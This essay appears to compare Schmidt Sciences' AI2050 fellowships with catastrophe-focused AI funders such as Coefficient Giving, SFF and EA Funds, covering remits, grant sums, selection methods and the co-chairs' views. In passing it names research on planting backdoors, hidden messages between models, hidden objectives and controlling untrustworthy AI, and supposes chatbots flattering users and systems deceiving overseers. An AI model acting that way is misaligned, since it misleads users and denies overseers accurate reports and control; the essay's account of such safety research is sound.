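Meanwhile, AI2050 was supporting kinds of work that the specialist programme had ruled out. Hendrycks was developing new safety methods, and Russell's project included formal verification, though of a different kind of AI. Three months after the agenda appeared, Schmidt Sciences named Grosse a fellow for a project about "potentially catastrophic capabilities". In late 2024, AI2050 was therefore a better fit than the safety programme for a researcher worried about AI disasters, despite its broader remit.

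In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for AI safety research. The programme, then called AI Safety Science, had been renamed the Science of Trustworthy AI by March 2026, when Cummings (2026) reported a new call for proposals in *Schmidt Sciences Opens $1M+ Grants for Trustworthy AI Research*. The largest grants exceed $5 million, roughly nine times the average maximum for a 2026 AI2050 fellow. The call seeks technical work to "understand, predict, and control risks from frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones, and still excludes policy analysis. The word "control" suggests more room for new safety methods than in 2024, when Schmidt Sciences concentrated on measurement.

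Schmidt Sciences uses "trustworthy" for both Perdomo's work on allocating tutoring fairly and Gleave's search for hidden objectives. The word can cover almost any failing, so the new name does not show whether the programme's concerns became milder or more severe.

Schmidt Sciences' spending on technical safety does appear to have grown. The new programme's $10 million came two months after AI2050 promised up to $12 million to its 2024 fellows. AI2050 would have had to commit five-sixths of that money to safety to match the new programme, which is unlikely because the fellows included a labour economist and a specialist in AI for scientific discovery. It is less clear that concern about catastrophe also grew, because the new programme began by excluding the subject.

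AI2050 chose Grosse after Schmidt Sciences had drafted the SAFE-AI agenda, and Gleave after Schmidt Sciences had announced the $10 million, so the evidence fits less well with the idea that alignment moved out of AI2050 and into the other programme. The two programmes also support different kinds of work. A nominated fellow can spend three years on an unusual idea such as Russell's, while an open call with grants of several million dollars can support a whole team on a problem that Schmidt Sciences has specified.

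## How does this framing differ from that of funders focused on existential risk?

Some philanthropic funders support AI research mainly to prevent a catastrophe. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants from 2017 until its managers closed it in 2026. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. "Transformative" AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

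| Funder | Stated reason for funding AI work | Main recipients | How it chooses them | Recent sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 | To make AI hugely beneficial by 2050 | University researchers | Closed nominations, expert review | Up to $16 million for the 2026 fellows |
| Coefficient Giving | Transformative AI may come soon and cause a catastrophe | Non-profits, also university labs and individuals | Its own staff search and investigate; some open calls | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
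| SFF | The long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life | Non-profits, some companies | Panels of evaluators, with Tallinn | $34 million in 2025; $20–40 million expected in 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | To help the arrival of transformative AI go well, mainly by reducing catastrophic risk | Individuals and new projects | Open applications, full-time staff | About $1 million to start with |

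AI2050 will pay out its $16 million over three years, whereas Coefficient expects to commit its billion in one.

### Catastrophe as a test for grants

Coefficient Giving starts from the dangers of AI. In 2025, its *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research asked scientists to prepare for AI systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them". Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, acknowledged AI's "enormous beneficial potential" but warned that misuse or loss of control could cause catastrophic harm, perhaps within 15 years.

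Coefficient also uses catastrophic risk to choose between applicants. It requires governance projects to have a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe, and rules out work without "likely major relevance" to such risks. It favours people who are "scope sensitive", meaning they care much more about a harm to a million people than about the same harm to a thousand. AI2050 could support a lawyer studying how courts should treat a hiring tool that marks down women, since bias is one of its examples under Hard Problem 2, but Coefficient's governance programme would almost certainly turn her down.

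Coefficient and EA Funds usually write about "global catastrophic risks" rather than "existential risks", and AI2050's list also mentions catastrophic risks. But applicants to Coefficient's governance programme have to address such risks, while AI2050 fellows can choose another subject.

SFF has a wider mission, though most of its money still goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis that classified 89 recipients based on their websites, estimated that AI received about $29 million of the $34 million.

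None of these funders has a counterpart to Hard Problem 1, under which AI2050 supports work on more powerful AI. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists some constructive uses of AI, such as healthcare technology, among Tallinn's priorities, along with speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. Coefficient also funds work on AI and health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call that gives particular attention to poorer countries but is not for developing new AI tools. A study of how African clinics should prepare for AI might qualify, but Kelly Chibale's drug-discovery project, which suits AI2050 well, probably would not.

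### Professors, non-profits and policy

AI2050 pays individual scholars, nearly all at universities, while Coefficient Giving's largest grants build organisations. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $160 million, more than AI2050's five-year pledge, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, is due to receive over $70 million in two years. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million.

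University researchers are also eligible for Coefficient's funding. Its 2025 technical call offered start-up money for new academic labs, and grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. So the two funders can't be distinguished simply by saying that AI2050 supports universities and Coefficient supports non-profits.

Catastrophe-focused funders emphasise policy work more than AI2050 does. Coefficient's governance call covered draft legislation, company policies, international agreements and liability law. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, Tallinn's 2025 round set aside $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute. It also recommended $772,000 for the advocacy arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, but only $289,000 for the centre itself. AI2050 includes governance under Hard Problem 8, and some of its fellows write about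 it, but a professor's research grant is not well suited to hiring staff who draft bills and meet legislators.

EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* offers small grants, typically between $10,000 and $150,000. Its predecessor made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That is an average of a little over $40,000 each. Someone without a university post can apply to the fund at any time, whereas AI2050 candidates must be well enough known for somebody to nominate them.

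The funders also make decisions differently. At Coefficient, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. It agreed to give the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million for an institute 12 days after first discussing the idea. SFF uses a more elaborate method:

1. Each evaluator estimates how much good every extra dollar would do at each applicant. One might think that the first $200,000 would keep a good team together but that more would achieve little.
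2. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much money to allocate on each evaluator's advice.
3. Software combines the estimates and suggests grants, which the evaluators discuss and revise.
4. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

One enthusiastic evaluator can therefore get a project funded even if the others are unimpressed. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received a recommendation of $1.6 million, nearly all of it from evaluators in one of the three panels.

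### Fellows with both kinds of funding

AI2050 nevertheless supports some of the same people. Hendrycks held an Open Philanthropy fellowship, as Schmidt Sciences notes in his profile. Adam Gleave also held one during his PhD, according to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. Both kinds of funder have since supported his research institute. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters in 2025. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a 2023 AI2050 fellow, was one of SFF's twelve evaluators that year. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn have also backed the AI Safety Fund, which gave more than $5 million to the 11 projects in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

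The research overlaps as well. Coefficient's 2025 technical call had 21 topics, and four of them closely match AI2050 projects:

- estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour (Roger Grosse)
- planting backdoors to test safety methods (Gleave)
- circuit breakers (Hendrycks)
- hidden messages between models (Christian Schroeder de Witt)

Stuart Russell's plan to replace today's dominant technology fits Coefficient's topics less well. The closest was more transparent designs for language models, but Coefficient set a "high bar" for that topic and encouraged applicants to choose something else. AI2050 was willing to back an unusual safety idea that a specialist funder might have refused.

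AI2050 funds AI researchers generally, and safety is not its main focus. *Schmidt Futures*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, originally described the $125 million as support for "AI safety researchers". After a reader objected that only "very roughly 40%" went to AI ethics and safety combined, the description was changed to "artificial intelligence researchers". The correction was right, although the reader gave no source for the 40%, so that figure is a guess.

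The other funders have also broadened somewhat. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each worth an estimated $2–4 million. EA Funds will consider grants for the welfare of digital minds, though it expects these to be a small minority. Because these funders give other causes their own budgets, or at least an expected share, donors can see roughly how much weight catastrophic risk gets. AI2050 hasn't published how it divides its money among the ten problems.

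### Arguments about breadth

Manyika has argued for attracting people from many fields. An economist who would ignore a funding call about human extinction might accept a fellowship on AI and jobs, then meet alignment researchers at the annual gathering and find a shared problem. However, influence can also run the other way, as Philip Torr's project for historians suggests. Specialist funders can recruit outsiders too. Coefficient said many researchers had recently switched into safety work, and Tsimerman's institute is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to do the same. A broad programme may attract a wider range of scholars, but specialist funders have more control over what newcomers work on.

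A second argument, published by Leech and colleagues, is that researchers can learn about later harms by studying present ones. Coefficient partly agrees. In its technical call, it invited scientists to provoke misbehaviour in current models so that they could learn to recognise it before a disaster. But it also warned that many current safety methods depend on AI being unable to outsmart people, and might fail once that changes. This is a good reason to study today's systems for faults that would matter in stronger ones, but a much weaker reason to study every harm that AI causes today. A chatbot that flatters its users to win approval may be an early version of a system that deceives its overseers, but an unfair rule for allocating school tutoring probably isn't.

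The main argument against breadth is that it dilutes effort. Coefficient turns down even good proposals to protect its "most important bets", and by that standard AI2050 should concentrate its few fellowships on the worst dangers. Coefficient has not made this criticism of AI2050 itself; it is an inference from how Coefficient works. The best reply is that the Schmidts might otherwise have spent the money on something other than safety, such as telescopes. Extra money for safety also matters less than it did in 2022. Even if AI2050 spent its entire 2026 budget on reducing catastrophic risk, it would add less than 2% to what Coefficient expects to commit that year. Coefficient now says that staff time is its main constraint, and EA Funds says that organisations are scarce. A professor who takes up alignment and trains ten students may therefore be worth more to the field than another grant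 to an established group. This is a good argument for using fellowships to recruit people into safety research, but it doesn't justify spending them on particle physics.

*Eric Schmidt's new AI2050 Fund* criticises AI2050 for also funding capabilities, and calls its first grants "very safe and conservative", meaning unadventurous. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* similarly describes Schmidt Sciences' wider AI work as more focused on broad benefits and accelerating capabilities. In AI2050's defence, its funding is tiny compared with industry's, and a model that predicts how a drug behaves doesn't do much to bring general-purpose AI closer. This defence is weaker for work on better reasoning or agents, which could make many kinds of system more powerful.

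Another objection to the motivating question is that people who assume success may overlook ways to fail. The research AI2050 has funded on deception and rare disasters shows that its fellows can avoid this mistake, but nobody at AI2050 has to list plausible disasters and check which ones lack a researcher. Coefficient asks for something close to this by including "threat modeling" among its governance topics. It also has a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, whereas a programme named after 2050 can more easily neglect a disaster in 2028.

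### The co-chairs' views on catastrophe

Public statements by AI2050's leaders suggest that they are more worried about catastrophe than its broad framing might imply. In May 2023 Manyika signed a one-sentence statement, published by Hendrycks's centre, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". SFF quotes the same sentence in explaining one of its 2026 rounds. AI2050's revised list, dated June 2023, did not mention extinction. Manyika evidently took the risk seriously when he left it out, so the omission is poor evidence of what he believes.

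Schmidt has been more explicit. At a Wall Street Journal event in May 2023, he called his concern about AI "existential", though he defined this as very many people being harmed or killed, which is closer to catastrophic risk. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The three warned of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and of developers losing control once AI systems do most AI research.

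Their main proposal is a form of deterrence. If the United States came close to building a superintelligence that would give it lasting dominance, China would have reason to stop the project, whether it feared that the United States would control the system or that no one would. It could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. Schmidt and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that the prospect of sabotage could deter both countries from racing ahead. They also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to make the United States less dependent on chips from Taiwan.

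Under the plan, a government that misjudged its rival's progress could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent. Still, people who were relaxed about AI would be unlikely to propose such a plan. One of the programme's chairs and one of its fellows wrote it, and it is far more specific about catastrophe than anything on AI2050's list.

Schmidt's more recent remarks are mixed. Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Bosnian report from September, quotes him answering "Turn it off" to a question about AI so advanced that people no longer understand what it is doing. A month later, in an interview summarised by InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), he described models that take about six months to build and two to test, then become outdated within five months of release. He warned that companies and countries that cannot keep up will be left behind. A developer under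 that much pressure would find it very hard to turn off its best system. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, went further in November. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. Schmidt may not share that view.

Manyika's job at Google raises a different concern, since the company is trying to build the powerful AI that Hard Problem 3 is supposed to make safe. A Google executive might find it easier to ask how AI turned out well than whether companies should stop building it. This too is an inference, and the choice of fellows doesn't show that Google influenced the selection. In the week of the launch, VentureBeat mentioned Manyika's job and Google's firing of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after a dispute over a paper critical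 of large language models. It did not connect him with her dismissal, and it welcomed AI2050 as a source of money for academics outside the big companies. Safety funders also have ties to the industry. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing managers noted that other funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees.
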